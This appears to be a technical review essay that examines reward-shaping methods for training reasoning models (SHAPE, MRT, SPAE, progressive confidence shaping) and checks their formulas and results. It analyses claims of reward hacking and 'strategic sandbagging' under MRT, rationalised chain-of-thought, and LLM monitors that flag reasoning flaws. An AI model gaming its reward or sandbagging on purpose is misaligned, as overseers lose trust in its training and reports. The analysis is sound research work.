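This is probably common. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured the importance of each sentence by sampling 100 full continuations with the sentence in place and comparing them with continuations where it was replaced by a sentence with a different meaning. The most important sentences were typically those where the model made a plan or backtracked on an earlier step. Such sentences rarely contain anything that helps a model answer within 16 tokens.

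Ai and colleagues accurately describe their potential as the "immediate solvability" of a state. They also treat a rise in this potential as progress towards the solution, which is not necessarily true.

### How SHAPE turns potential into a training signal

SHAPE adapts SPO's way of cutting traces. It finds points where the next-token distribution has high entropy, which Ai and colleagues consider a better sign of a decision than low probability. It then drops some of these points until the trace has a fixed number of segments, eight for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 16 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The potential at each boundary is the share of forced answers that are correct.

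The advantage of segment k is

Aₖ = R + α(γₖΦₖ₊₁ − Φₖ)

Here R is the outcome reward, Φₖ is the potential at the start of the segment, Φₖ₊₁ is the potential at its end, and α is 0.3. Unlike in ordinary shaping, the discount depends on the segment's length Lₖ:

γₖ = max(0.9, 1 − 0.1 × Lₖ/L_ref)

L_ref is a reference length that the trainer sets by hand. If it were 1,000 tokens, a segment of 500 tokens would get a discount of 0.95, and any segment of 1,000 tokens or more would get 0.9.

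Two segments that both reach the reference length and raise the potential by 0.3 can get different shaping terms. A segment that goes from 0.1 to 0.4 gets 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26, while one that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.21. Ai and colleagues call the difference between the rise in potential and the shaping term a reasoning tax. It equals (1 − γₖ)Φₖ₊₁, which is 0.04 for the first segment and 0.09 for the second. (They give an approximation that uses Φₖ.) The tax grows with length and with potential, so extra length reduces the shaping term very little when the model has little idea of the answer, and more once it could already answer.

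Ai and colleagues intend the difference between 0.26 and 0.21 because they consider a breakthrough from a low point more valuable than a refinement near the end. To support this, they tested how well gains in potential predicted a trace's eventual success, using about 410,000 segments from a SHAPE training run. A gain from a low start (0.25 or less) predicted success about 18% more strongly than the same gain from a high start (0.5 or more). But they had removed large drops to zero from the low group only, so the data for the two groups aren't comparable.

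A more basic problem is that this preference cancels out when training compares continuations from the same point, because Φₖ is the same for all of them. From 0.1, a full-length segment that reaches 0.4 gets 0.26 and one that stays at 0.1 gets −0.01, a difference of 0.27. From 0.6, a full-length segment that reaches 0.9 gets 0.21 and one that stays at 0.6 gets −0.06, again a difference of 0.27. On average, then, the update pushes equally hard for both breakthroughs, but it still favors shorter segments. Halving a full-length segment adds 0.045 to its reward if it ends at a potential of 0.9, and 0.02 if it ends at 0.4.

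Multiplying by α makes these amounts small. In a correct trace, where R = 1, the two segments get advantages of 1.078 and 1.063. Even a segment that lowered the potential from 1 to 0 would get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. So in correct traces SHAPE only reinforces backward steps less, although Ai and colleagues claim that it strictly penalizes them. In a wrong trace, R = 0 and the advantage is just the shaping term, so a segment that made progress can get a positive advantage.

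SHAPE then divides the credit within each segment. It measures how many standard deviations each token's entropy is above or below the segment's average, and scales the token's advantage up if it is above and down if it is below, within fixed limits. If the scaling strength were 0.2, a token one standard deviation above the average would get 1.2 times the segment's advantage. Tokens where the model was choosing between real alternatives therefore get more of the credit, or more of the blame if the segment's advantage is negative.

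### What the ablations support

Ai and colleagues removed or changed these parts one at a time on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The clearest effects were on length. Replacing the length-dependent discount with a constant 0.9 lengthened answers by 12.8% on the AIME 2024 competition and by 21.8% on AIME 2025. A constant discount applies equally to short and long segments, so it doesn't reward brevity. Lowering the floor from 0.9 to 0.7 shortened answers by more than a quarter, but accuracy collapsed.

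They explain the collapse with a condition on the discount. A segment that raises the potential should get a positive shaping term, which requires γₖ to exceed Φₖ/Φₖ₊₁. With eight forced answers per point, the strictest requirement comes from a rise from 7/8 to 1, which needs a discount above 0.875. A floor of 0.9 satisfies this. At 0.7, a rise from 5/8 to 7/8 gets 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625 = −0.013, a penalty for getting closer to the answer.

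The calculation is right but can't fully explain the collapse. Ai and colleagues say that violating the condition makes collapse "mathematically inevitable", yet a floor of 0.8 also violates it and lowered the AIME 2024 score by less than one point. The threshold also depends on how many answers the trainer samples. With 16 answers sampled at each point, the hardest case would be a rise from 15/16 to 1, and SHAPE's own floor of 0.9 would violate the condition.

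The accuracy differences for the other parts are mostly too small to interpret. Replacing the entropy-based segments lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 0.3 points, and raising the floor to 0.95 increased it by 0.5. Each score is based on 32 answers to each of 30 problems, which leaves a sampling error of up to about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. Accuracy did rise with more segments up to eight, then levelled off. Training with eight segments took 1.17 times as long as training with one.

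On problems they couldn't solve, GRPO-trained models often kept generating until the 32,000-token limit, while SHAPE-trained models rarely did. Ai and colleagues credit the tax with ending these attempts early, but this conflicts with the formula. The tax is proportional to potential, which stays at zero on a problem the model can't solve, so a segment of any length gets 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The models may instead learn to write less on problems where the tax does apply, and then do the same on the ones they can't solve.

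### Does MRT reward detours?

Ai and colleagues present SHAPE as a correction to MRT, which in their account has a loophole. They give MRT's advantage for segment k as

Aₖ = R + α(R − Φₖ)

The bonus is largest when a segment starts from a low potential and the trace ends correctly. A model could therefore, they argue, deliberately steer into bad positions in order to collect bonuses for recovering from them. They call this strategic sandbagging. (Elsewhere in the same paper they describe MRT's reward as "not hackable".)

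Some numbers show why the charge looks plausible. Two traces each have two segments left, and both end correctly. In the direct one, both segments start at a potential of 0.5. In the detour, the first segment starts at 0.5 and drags the potential down to 0.1, and the second recovers. With α = 0.3, the advantages are:

| | First segment | Second segment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trace | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
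| Detour | 1.15 | 1.27 | 2.42 |

Although the detour's advantages have the higher sum, training applies each advantage only to the tokens of its own segment. The segment that caused the low point would have received 1.15 even if it hadn't caused it. The extra 0.12 goes to the segment that recovered, which the model writes after the low point has occurred, so the low reading serves only as a baseline, like SHAPE's Φₖ.

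The segment that caused the fall also loses credit if the detour makes success less likely, because its average advantage is 1.3 times the chance that the trace succeeds, minus 0.15. MRT's formula, as Ai and colleagues write it, therefore gives on average the same update as the outcome reward alone, scaled up by 1.3. That is a separate but fair criticism of a method that is supposed to reward progress.

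The formula also differs from Qu and colleagues' definition of progress in MRT, which is the success rate after an episode minus the success rate before it. Under their definition, the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 earns −0.4 and the recovery to 1 earns +0.9, for a total of 0.5, the same as for the direct trace. In their training objective, the text before each episode comes from an earlier version of the model, so the current model can't increase its reward by first lowering its own success rate.

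The version that Ai and colleagues criticize probably comes from how Qu and colleagues implement MRT with reinforcement learning. The earlier model writes a trace up to a random episode. From there, the current model writes a group of continuations to the end and a group of forced answers, and the bonus compares the two. For a single continuation, the bonus is R − Φ. But every continuation in the group shares the same starting text, and the update applies to the continuations, so the model isn't rewarded for having written a bad beginning.

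The criticism would apply to an implementation that summed the R − Φₖ bonuses over a whole trace and gave every token the total. The segment that caused the low point would then share in the extra 0.12. Ai and colleagues rule this out when they write that the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum. The potentials do cancel under Qu and colleagues' definition, but not under the formula in *SHAPE*, where each Φₖ appears only once, with a minus sign.

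The evidence for sandbagging is a plot of how often the potential fell from one segment to the next during training. The rate declined steadily with SHAPE. With MRT it was volatile and had clear spikes late in training, which Ai and colleagues interpret as the model gaming its reward. But SHAPE's signal goes down whenever the potential falls, so a SHAPE-trained model should show fewer falls whether or not MRT encourages them. Falls can also come from harmless checks or sampling noise. A run with GRPO would be a more informative comparison because GRPO has no bonus to game. If its rate of falls looks like MRT's, the bonus isn't the cause.

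Qu and colleagues report contrary evidence. They stopped their trained models at several token budgets and measured the answers' accuracy. A model that took deliberate detours should do badly when interrupted, but the MRT-trained models did better than those trained on outcomes alone. The two papers may not have tested quite the same method, since Ai and colleagues describe MRT as cutting traces at delimiters such as line breaks, while Qu and colleagues cut them where the model changes course.

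### What remains of the 1999 guarantee

*TACO* also uses forced answers as a potential, and treats the shaping theorem as a reason to think the method is sound rather than a guarantee. The theorem assumes that extra rewards add up step by step, but GRPO normalizes whole traces against each other. SHAPE departs further from the theorem in two ways.

One is the variable discount, which Ai and colleagues introduce on purpose. When γₖ changes with length and the rest of the return has no discount, the shaping terms no longer cancel:

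sum of shaping terms = Φ(end) − Φ(start) − sum of (1 − γₖ)Φₖ₊₁

The last part is the total tax. It makes shorter traces preferable, as intended. It also has a side effect, which shows up in two traces of four full-length segments that both start at 0.1 and end at 1:

| Potential after each segment | Sum of shaping terms |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.77 |

The trace whose potential stayed low until its last segment has the higher total because there was little potential to penalize. If training used these totals, SHAPE would itself reward a model for keeping its potential low. SHAPE avoids this as MRT does, by giving each segment only its own term.

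SHAPE's other departure from ordinary shaping is that it credits each segment with only its own term, which would break the guarantee even without the variable discount. In ordinary shaping, a step gets credit for its own extra reward and all the later ones. With γ = 1 these add up to Φ(end) − Φₖ, so the potential right after the step, Φₖ₊₁, cancels. SHAPE leaves out the later terms, so Φₖ₊₁ remains. VinePPO and SPO also use only one term, but the one-step difference is the correct advantage for their potential, which is the chance of eventual success, and not for one based on forced answers. Leaving aside the baseline Φₖ, SHAPE rewards each segment for the outcome plus 0.3 times the discounted chance of answering correctly right after it.

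This can give the worse of two options a higher average signal. Suppose the model can either set up a careful calculation or take a shortcut. The calculation succeeds 70% of the time, but after setting it up the model has only a 5% chance of being right if it has to answer immediately. The shortcut succeeds 60% of the time, and the model has the same 60% chance if it has to answer immediately. With a discount of 0.9, the average signal is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.71 for the calculation and 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.76 for the shortcut, so training favours the shortcut. The extra term can't exceed 0.3, so an option that succeeds more often by at least 30 percentage points still gets the higher signal.

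Ai and colleagues replace the guarantee with a property they call task consistency. They show that the advantages over a trace add up to at most α if the trace is wrong and at least 1 − α if it is correct. Every correct trace therefore has a higher total than every wrong one when α is below 0.5, and at their setting of 0.3 the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7. The proof is sound, and it means a model can't earn more from short wrong answers than from long correct ones. But the proof only compares finished traces. Partway through a trace, the choice may be between, for example, a 70% and a 60% chance of finishing correctly, and SHAPE can push the model towards the 60% option even when α is below 0.5.

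## How can a reward tell justified confidence from false confidence?

SHAPE counts how many forced answers are correct, so a wrong answer scores zero whether the model guessed it or is sure of it. The probability of the gold answer, which PACR uses, has a similar limitation, since it can be equally low for a model that is still exploring and for one that has committed to a wrong answer. An exploring model needs to keep reasoning, while a committed one first has to give up its conclusion. (Committing to a wrong answer often pushes the gold answer's probability down further, which PACR would register as a fall.)

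SPAE, the method of Wu and colleagues, measures both the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and how confident the model is in its own answer. It combines the two into a potential between −1 and 1. The potential is near 1 if the model is confident in the correct answer, near 0 if it isn't confident in any answer, and near −1 if it is confident in a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call false confidence.

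### Two readings from one probe

SPAE ends a reasoning step at every full stop followed by a blank line. In pilot runs, cutting at every blank line often split multi-line calculations. After each step, the trainer appends the heading "Final Answer" and the opening of a boxed answer. The model then writes five continuations of at most 10 tokens each, using the same sampling settings as for the reasoning.

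The first reading is self-anchored. At each token of a continuation, SPAE calculates the entropy H = −Σ p ln p over all the tokens the model could write next. It averages H over the continuation and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

Conf = exp(−average H)

It then averages Conf over the five continuations.

The second reading is gold-anchored. It is the average probability of the gold answer's m tokens:

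Acc = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

### How the potential combines them

The potential is

Φ = 1.5 × Acc × Conf + 0.5 × Acc − Conf

At the extremes it takes these values:

| Acc | Conf | Potential | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Exploring |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Sure of the right answer |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Sure of a wrong answer |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Can't really occur |

The last combination can't really occur because a model that gives every gold token a probability of 1 has no uncertainty left about its answer. But the 0.5 still matters, since it affects every reading in between. Rearranging the formula shows how:

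Φ = Conf × (1.5 × Acc − 1) + 0.5 × Acc

Higher confidence raises the potential when Acc is above 2/3 and lowers it when Acc is below 2/3, even if the gold answer is already the model's most probable answer. If Wu and colleagues had assigned the impossible state 0 instead of 0.5 and kept the other three values, the turning point would be 1/2.

The formula does separate the two traces from the earlier example, which both give the gold answer a probability of 0.05. The figures here assume single-token answers. If the undecided trace spreads the remaining 0.95 evenly over 50 wrong answers, its Conf is 0.02 and its potential is 0.01. If the other trace puts 0.90 on one wrong answer and 0.05 on another, its Conf is 0.67 and its potential is −0.60.

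With longer answers, a model can be confident in a wrong number that starts with the same digit as the right one. If Acc is 0.30 and Conf is 0.90, the potential is 0.405 + 0.15 − 0.90 = −0.345.

SPAE treats a problem as solved once the potential passes 0.9, which it calls saturation. If Acc and Conf are equal, each must be about 0.96 to reach this threshold. The threshold allows a smaller shortfall in correctness than in confidence. Acc has to exceed 0.95 when Conf is 1, but Conf only has to exceed 0.8 when Acc is 1.

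Averaging over tokens can distort both readings. Suppose the gold answer is 540, each digit is a token, and the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer 549. The first two gold digits then have probability 1 and the last has probability 0, so Acc is 0.67. Conf is 1, so the potential is +0.33 even though the answer is wrong. This could matter in practice because all 17,000 of SPAE's training questions have integer answers.

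The code may not work this way. Wu and colleagues show a final potential of −1.0 for the trace in which the model abandoned 540 for 555. But 540 and 555 share a first digit, so if each digit were a separate token, the potential couldn't fall below about −0.33. Either their model treated 540 as a single token, as some models do, or the code measures correctness differently from the published formula.

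### From potential to advantage

SPAE changes the outcome advantage in two ways:

advantage = outcome advantage × f + ξ × g

The first change, the saturation penalty, multiplies the outcome advantage by

f = 1 − α(1 − exp(−n))

where n is the number of earlier steps with a potential above 0.9. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.5, so f is 1 until the problem is solved, then 0.68 after one saturated step, 0.57 after two, and close to 0.5 from then on. They describe this as a slow decline that then becomes rapid, to leave room for a brief check. In fact the first saturated step causes almost two thirds of the total reduction.

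In a correct trace with an outcome advantage of 0.75, the first check after the solution gets 0.51 and the next gets 0.43. Both are positive, so the update reinforces checking, but less than it reinforces solving. The pressure to stop probably arises when the model chooses between closing its reasoning and starting another step. SPAE assigns every token to a reasoning step, and the marker that closes the reasoning presumably belongs to the last one. If the model stops right after its first saturated step, the marker gets the full 0.75, while the first word of another check would get 0.51. If it stops one step later, the gap is smaller, with 0.51 for the marker and 0.43 for the first word of another check.

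The second change, difference shaping, rewards changes in potential. SPAE subtracts the previous step's potential from the current one and rescales the result so that the largest fall in the training batch becomes 0 and the largest rise becomes 1. If d is the rescaled change, then

g = exp(d) − average of exp(d) over the batch

The weight ξ is 0.5, and the first step of each trace gets g = 0. The exponential gives a large rise more weight than an equally large fall. As in SHAPE, each step gets only its own change, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't apply.

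Difference shaping can reward a step even when the gold answer remains as improbable as before. A model that moves from sure of a wrong answer to unsure raises its potential from −1 to 0, the same gain as moving from unsure to sure of the right answer. A reward based only on the gold answer's probability might not reward the first change.

A trace that finds the right answer and then loses it shows how the two parts interact. Suppose its outcome advantage is −0.25, as for the six wrong answers in the group of eight. Suppose also that the batch contains changes from −2 to +2, and that most steps change very little:

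| Step | Change in potential | Outcome part | Shaping part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine step before the solution | 0 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| Derives the right answer | +1 | −0.25 | +0.23 | −0.02 |
| Harmless recheck | 0 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Throws the answer into doubt | −1 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.32 |

The saturation penalty has the opposite of its intended effect here. It also shrinks negative advantages, so the steps after the solution get less blame than the steps that led to it. Difference shaping corrects this at the two turning points, but the routine steps of a sound derivation still get more blame than the recheck. SPAE then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which doesn't change their order. Applying the penalty only to correct traces would avoid the problem.

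### Over-checking and right-to-wrong failures

Wu and colleagues also use the potential to describe how models behave. They count a step as checking if the potential passed 0.9 at any earlier step in the trace, and as solving otherwise. Over-checking means generating extra checking tokens that use more computation without improving the answer. A right-to-wrong failure is a trace in which the potential passes 0.9 at some point but the final answer is wrong.

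They measured checking and right-to-wrong failures on the AIME 2024 competition with three models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B. In correct responses, roughly a quarter to a third of the tokens went to checking. Right-to-wrong failures made up 4.91%, 6.29% and 16.07% of the three models' incorrect responses, and a smaller share of all responses.

Other studies find the same excess of checking without using a probe. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark every place where a trace states a candidate answer. Across eight models and five mathematics benchmarks, more than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Self-Verification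 Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 85–95% of rechecks of intermediate results only confirmed them.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a manual check of 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter model's correct answer to an AIME problem became wrong when the model had more tokens to think. In 54 cases (67.5%), the model explicitly abandoned the correct answer. In one of these, it had counted 220 by a standard argument, then raised the possibility that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. The other 26 cases involved divergent exploration or degraded output, so not every such flip comes from excessive checking.

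### What happens if checking stops

To test whether checking does harm, Wu and colleagues stopped a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning as soon as the potential passed 0.9. On 60 AIME problems with 16 responses each, accuracy rose from 46.04% to 48.44%, average length fell from 13,765 to 12,931 tokens, and right-to-wrong failures disappeared.

The result of this test was almost guaranteed. The potential depends on the gold answer, so the intervention stops a trace only when the model is about to answer correctly. Traces heading for a wrong answer continue and can still benefit from further checks. The test shows that checking sometimes turns correct answers into wrong ones, but not that models would do better with less checking overall.

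Kang and colleagues tested the more realistic version, in which the program that stops the trace has no access to the correct answer. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They also trained two models on traces cut at different candidates, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on traces cut at the sixth candidate gave about 4 points higher accuracy than training on traces cut at the first, almost entirely because the trained models' first answers were better. The training was supervised and used another model's traces, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning, but it is a reason not to treat redundant checks as worthless.

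The quality of the checks may also be part of the problem, and a reward that discourages checking can't train a model to check better. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking led the model QwQ to correct none of its wrong answers and to change three right answers to wrong ones. But when the researchers cut off 62 failed traces from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 after the first wrong answer and prompted for specific kinds of reflection, such as finding the cause of the error, the models corrected 43 of them.

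SPAE reduces checking. For the 7-billion-parameter model, checking tokens in correct AIME responses fell from 1,511 before training to 614 after, and solving tokens fell from 4,354 to 3,483. Right-to-wrong failures fell from 8.10% of incorrect responses to 2.65%. These figures come from the same potential that SPAE trains on, so they could improve partly because training changed how the model responds to the probe. But a simple word count supports them, since steps with expressions such as "wait" or "alternatively" fell from 17.72 to 9.08 per correct response.

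The starting rate of right-to-wrong failures is uncertain. Wu and colleagues give 8.10% in this comparison but 5.4% in the stopping test, for what appears to be the same model and problems. If every removed failure became a correct answer, accuracy would rise by 4.4 points at the higher rate and 2.9 at the lower one. The actual rise of 2.4 points fits the lower rate better.

### Does the potential detect the solution?

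In the appendices of the published paper, Wu and colleagues test whether the potential saturates when the model solves the problem. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, read each trace and marked the first sentence that established the correct answer. They then compared the step containing that sentence with the first step above the threshold:

| Threshold | Same step | Too early | Too late | Average distance in steps |
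|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.8% | 86.2% | 1.0% | 19.92 |
| 0.7 | 64.5% | 33.0% | 2.5% | 8.45 |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 3.86 |
| 0.95 | 80.5% | 5.5% | 14.0% | 5.12 |

A threshold of 0.9 matches best. Wu and colleagues had already used it in a January 2026 preprint, where they tested no other value, so they probably didn't choose it to fit this table.

Although 86% of the traces match exactly, the average distance is 3.86 steps, so the other 14% must be off by about 28 steps on average. Most of these large misses are early. An early reading may be correct, because a model may be able to give the right answer long before it has written out the derivation. But SPAE would then treat the rest of the derivation as checking and reduce its reward.

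The test also covers only traces that end in a correct answer, since the larger model's instructions describe the response as already verified. It therefore excludes right-to-wrong failures, where a high potential might more often reflect a lucky guess or an answer the model was only considering.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues measured the sampling noise in the readings by taking 16 continuations at each step and calculating how much the readings varied between them. The variance of Conf was highest in the middle of the traces, at 0.0040. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.06 for one continuation and under 0.03 for an average of five, which is small on a scale from −1 to 1.

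They report a similar variance for Acc, but Acc should be the same for all 16 continuations because the published formula depends only on the trace and the gold answer. This is another sign that the code may calculate correctness differently.

A reading can have low noise at one point and still vary from step to step. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) finds that forced answers to numeric and multiple-choice questions briefly flip about three times per trace, changing and then reverting within a few steps. If the model is confident in both the original and the temporary answer, SPAE's potential could swing from near 1 to near −1 and back. Difference shaping would then penalize one step heavily and reward another, though perhaps neither affected the final answer.

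### Does the confidence term help?

The most direct test of the confidence reading is to remove it. Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with Φ = Acc and compared it with full SPAE on six benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPAE | 63.86% | 6,825 |
| Without the confidence term | 62.43% | 6,967 |
| Without difference shaping | 62.47% | 6,773 |
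| Without the saturation penalty | 63.98% | 7,517 |

Removing the confidence term lowered accuracy by 1.43 points, about as much as removing difference shaping. This left almost none of SPAE's gain over an outcome-only baseline, which scored 62.41%. The saturation penalty shortened responses without improving accuracy.

Accuracy fell on all six benchmarks without the confidence term. The largest drop, 2.58 points, was on a set of 674 olympiad problems. With 16 responses per problem, random variation in the sampled answers can't explain a drop that large. Variation between training runs still could, since the comparison seems to use only one run of each version.

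Removing confidence from Φ changed when the saturation penalty starts, as well as how false confidence is treated. In full SPAE, a completely confident model saturates only when Acc is above 0.95, but with Φ = Acc the threshold is 0.9. The penalty therefore starts earlier without confidence, which could lower accuracy by discouraging useful steps. Raising the threshold to 0.95 in that version would have largely removed this difference.

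Wu and colleagues also don't report how often models reach a potential near −1, or whether training makes this rarer. The count of right-to-wrong failures doesn't measure this, because it includes only traces that were correct at some point. It leaves out traces in which the model settles on a wrong answer early and never considers the right one, which are clear cases of false confidence.

### What the formula assumes

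Wu and colleagues set the coefficients by hand to keep the potential between −1 and 1 and to separate the three states. They varied the strength of the penalty and the shaping, but did not vary the coefficients except by removing Conf. The coefficients put being sure of a wrong answer as far below being unsure as being sure of the right answer is above it. A score of −1 may be too harsh for a confident wrong answer, because a model might benefit from trying one and ruling it out.

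The formula also assumes that a model that is still exploring spreads its probability widely when forced to answer. If the model instead puts most of its probability on a default guess, Conf will be high and the potential will be strongly negative, even though the model would have dropped the guess with further reasoning.

*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes confident errors without using probes. It compares the probability of a whole wrong response under the current model with its probability under a reference model, and adjusts the penalty according to the logarithm of the ratio. This targets wrong responses that training has made more likely. The ratio doesn't measure how sure the model is of its answer or show where in the trace the model went wrong.

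SPAE needs the gold answer to locate that point, and the answer must be in a form that the model can reproduce token by token. This limits SPAE to training questions with short, known answers.

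## Can a model be confident in the right answer too early?

SPAE gives its highest potential to a model that is confident in the right answer, however early in the trace this happens. Gai and colleagues instead treat early confidence as a warning sign. They call it premature confidence, which means settling on an answer before writing the reasoning that is supposed to produce it. In their view, the rest of the trace then only rationalizes that answer, so it is more likely to contain mistakes. They test this on existing models, then train other models to become confident later.

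### The early-answering test

The measurement comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which investigated whether a chain of thought explains how a model reached its answer. The researchers had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions from eight sets. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer from what remained, and counted how often that answer matched the one given after the full trace. If the answers match from the start, the reasoning probably didn't produce them.

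The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Larger models tended to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on addition, models of the same size depended less on their reasoning when the sums were easier.

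Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other question set except algebra, but reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

### How Gai and colleagues define premature confidence

Gai and colleagues start from their eleven evenly spaced readings of how often a forced answer matches the model's own final answer. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between these readings and their positions in the trace. This correlation depends only on the order of the readings, so it is 1 if every reading is higher than the one before, however small the increases, and near 0 if there is no trend. They classify a trace as premature if its correlation is below 0.4 and progressive otherwise.

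The correlation measures whether confidence rises, which isn't the same as whether it starts low. Some invented traces show the difference:

| Readings at the eleven checkpoints | Correlation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 0.90 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 | 1.00 | Progressive |
| 0 before any reasoning, then 1 from the 10% checkpoint on | 0.50 | Progressive |
| 0 up to the 90% checkpoint, then 1 at the end | 0.50 | Progressive |
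| 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 1 | 0.04 | Premature |

The second model settles on an answer within the first tenth of its trace but still counts as progressive, while the last one doesn't settle on an answer until the end but counts as premature. If all eleven readings are equal, the correlation is undefined. Gai and colleagues presumably count such traces as premature when the readings are high, since that is how they describe the typical case.

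They also tried a different measure, a weighted sum of the readings, which gave the same label to 89–96% of the traces on each benchmark. But they appear to have chosen a separate cutoff for each benchmark to make the two measures agree.

### Do early answers go with flawed reasoning?

Gai and colleagues audited traces from two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's o3-mini acted as the monitor. It split each trace into single statements and checked each one against the question and the statements before it. It flagged misreadings, ignored evidence, unsupported claims, contradictions and conclusions that didn't follow. The average number of flaws per trace was:

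| Benchmark | Premature | Progressive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (commonsense questions) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (law-school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (long puzzles such as murder mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

Premature traces have more flaws on all four benchmarks, but the difference is large only on CSQA. On MuSR it is so small that premature traces have fewer flaws at some cutoffs above 0.4. Gai and colleagues write that premature confidence "strongly predicts flawed reasoning across tasks and model scales", which overstates the results on GPQA and MuSR.

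Even the CSQA result depends on a small number of traces. The percentages that Gai and colleagues report at nine cutoffs are all consistent with a sample of 197 traces, 30 of them premature. If so, 12 of the 30 premature traces (40.0%) had at least one flaw, compared with 27 of the 167 progressive ones (16.2%). A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but 30 premature traces are too few for finer comparisons.

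In one such comparison, Gai and colleagues repeated the analysis using only traces that ended in a correct answer, because wrong answers often come with bad reasoning. They highlight a cutoff of 0.5, where 12.5% of premature and 3.7% of progressive CSQA traces had a flaw. At their default cutoff of 0.4, the figures are 10.0% and 4.8%, consistent with 2 of 20 traces and 7 of 146. With one fewer flawed premature trace, the difference would almost disappear. On GPQA, the gap among correct traces is 14.6 points at a cutoff of 0.4 and 3.5 points at 0.5.

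By these counts, the model was right on 20 of the 30 premature CSQA traces (67%) and 146 of the 167 progressive ones (87%), so the premature traces can't all come from questions that were easy for the model.

Gai and colleagues also replaced o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the monitor. On CSQA, it found flaws in 30.0% of premature traces and 20.4% of progressive ones, but there were so few premature traces that the gap could easily be chance. It flagged about 90% of all traces on GPQA and LSAT and every trace on MuSR, so the share of flawed traces can't be used to assess premature confidence on those datasets. They report that premature traces still had more flaws per trace. The two monitors agreed on whether a CSQA trace had any flaw 83.8% of the time, compared with about 67% if they had flagged traces at random at the same rates.

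The monitor's judgments may also be wrong. The most common type of flaw was a final answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. Gai and colleagues illustrate this with a question about James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program. The model must choose an idea that James might not like. In its trace, the model writes that he would probably favour a "control model", and it answers "manual". Gai and colleagues consider this answer the opposite of what the reasoning suggests. But the question asks what James might not like, so not choosing the model he favours seems consistent with the reasoning.

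Gai and colleagues also studied how premature confidence develops during training, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With an outcome-only reward, some versions of a 3-billion-parameter model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When told to explain its thinking, one of these versions solved 59 of 100 problems, and the monitor found 169 flaws. A version that had kept reasoning solved 98, and the monitor found 2 flaws. This shows that a model can learn to answer without useful reasoning, but the instruction also made the first model respond differently from how it had learned to, which may explain some of its errors.

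In another sample of 100 Countdown traces, 40.8% of the premature traces had flaws, compared with 13.8% of the progressive ones. For this sample, Gai and colleagues measured agreement with the gold answer instead of the model's own answer. A trace that never finds the gold answer then has readings near zero throughout, so it counts as premature even if the model was never confident in any answer. Failed traces also tend to have more flaws, which would produce a gap in flaw rates even if the model never committed to an answer early.

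### Progressive confidence shaping

The training method, progressive confidence shaping, takes six gold-anchored readings of each trace, at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. It combines them with fixed weights:

score = 0.5c₀ + 0.3c₁ + 0.1c₂ − 0.1c₃ − 0.3c₄ − 0.5c₅

Early confidence raises the score and late confidence lowers it. The trainer multiplies the score by a coefficient η and subtracts the result from the GRPO advantage of every token in the trace, so a positive score is a penalty and a negative score a bonus.

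In the general description, each reading is the share of ten sampled answers that match the gold answer. The Countdown runs work this way, but the mathematics and science runs save computation by using the gold answer's probability directly. Gai and colleagues switch from the model's own answer to the gold answer mainly because the existing checker can then judge the forced answers, and because a failed trace can earn credit if it reaches the gold answer along the way.

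For the five-step trace from the first section, the score is

0.010 + 0.015 + 0.040 − 0.030 − 0.270 − 0.475 = −0.71

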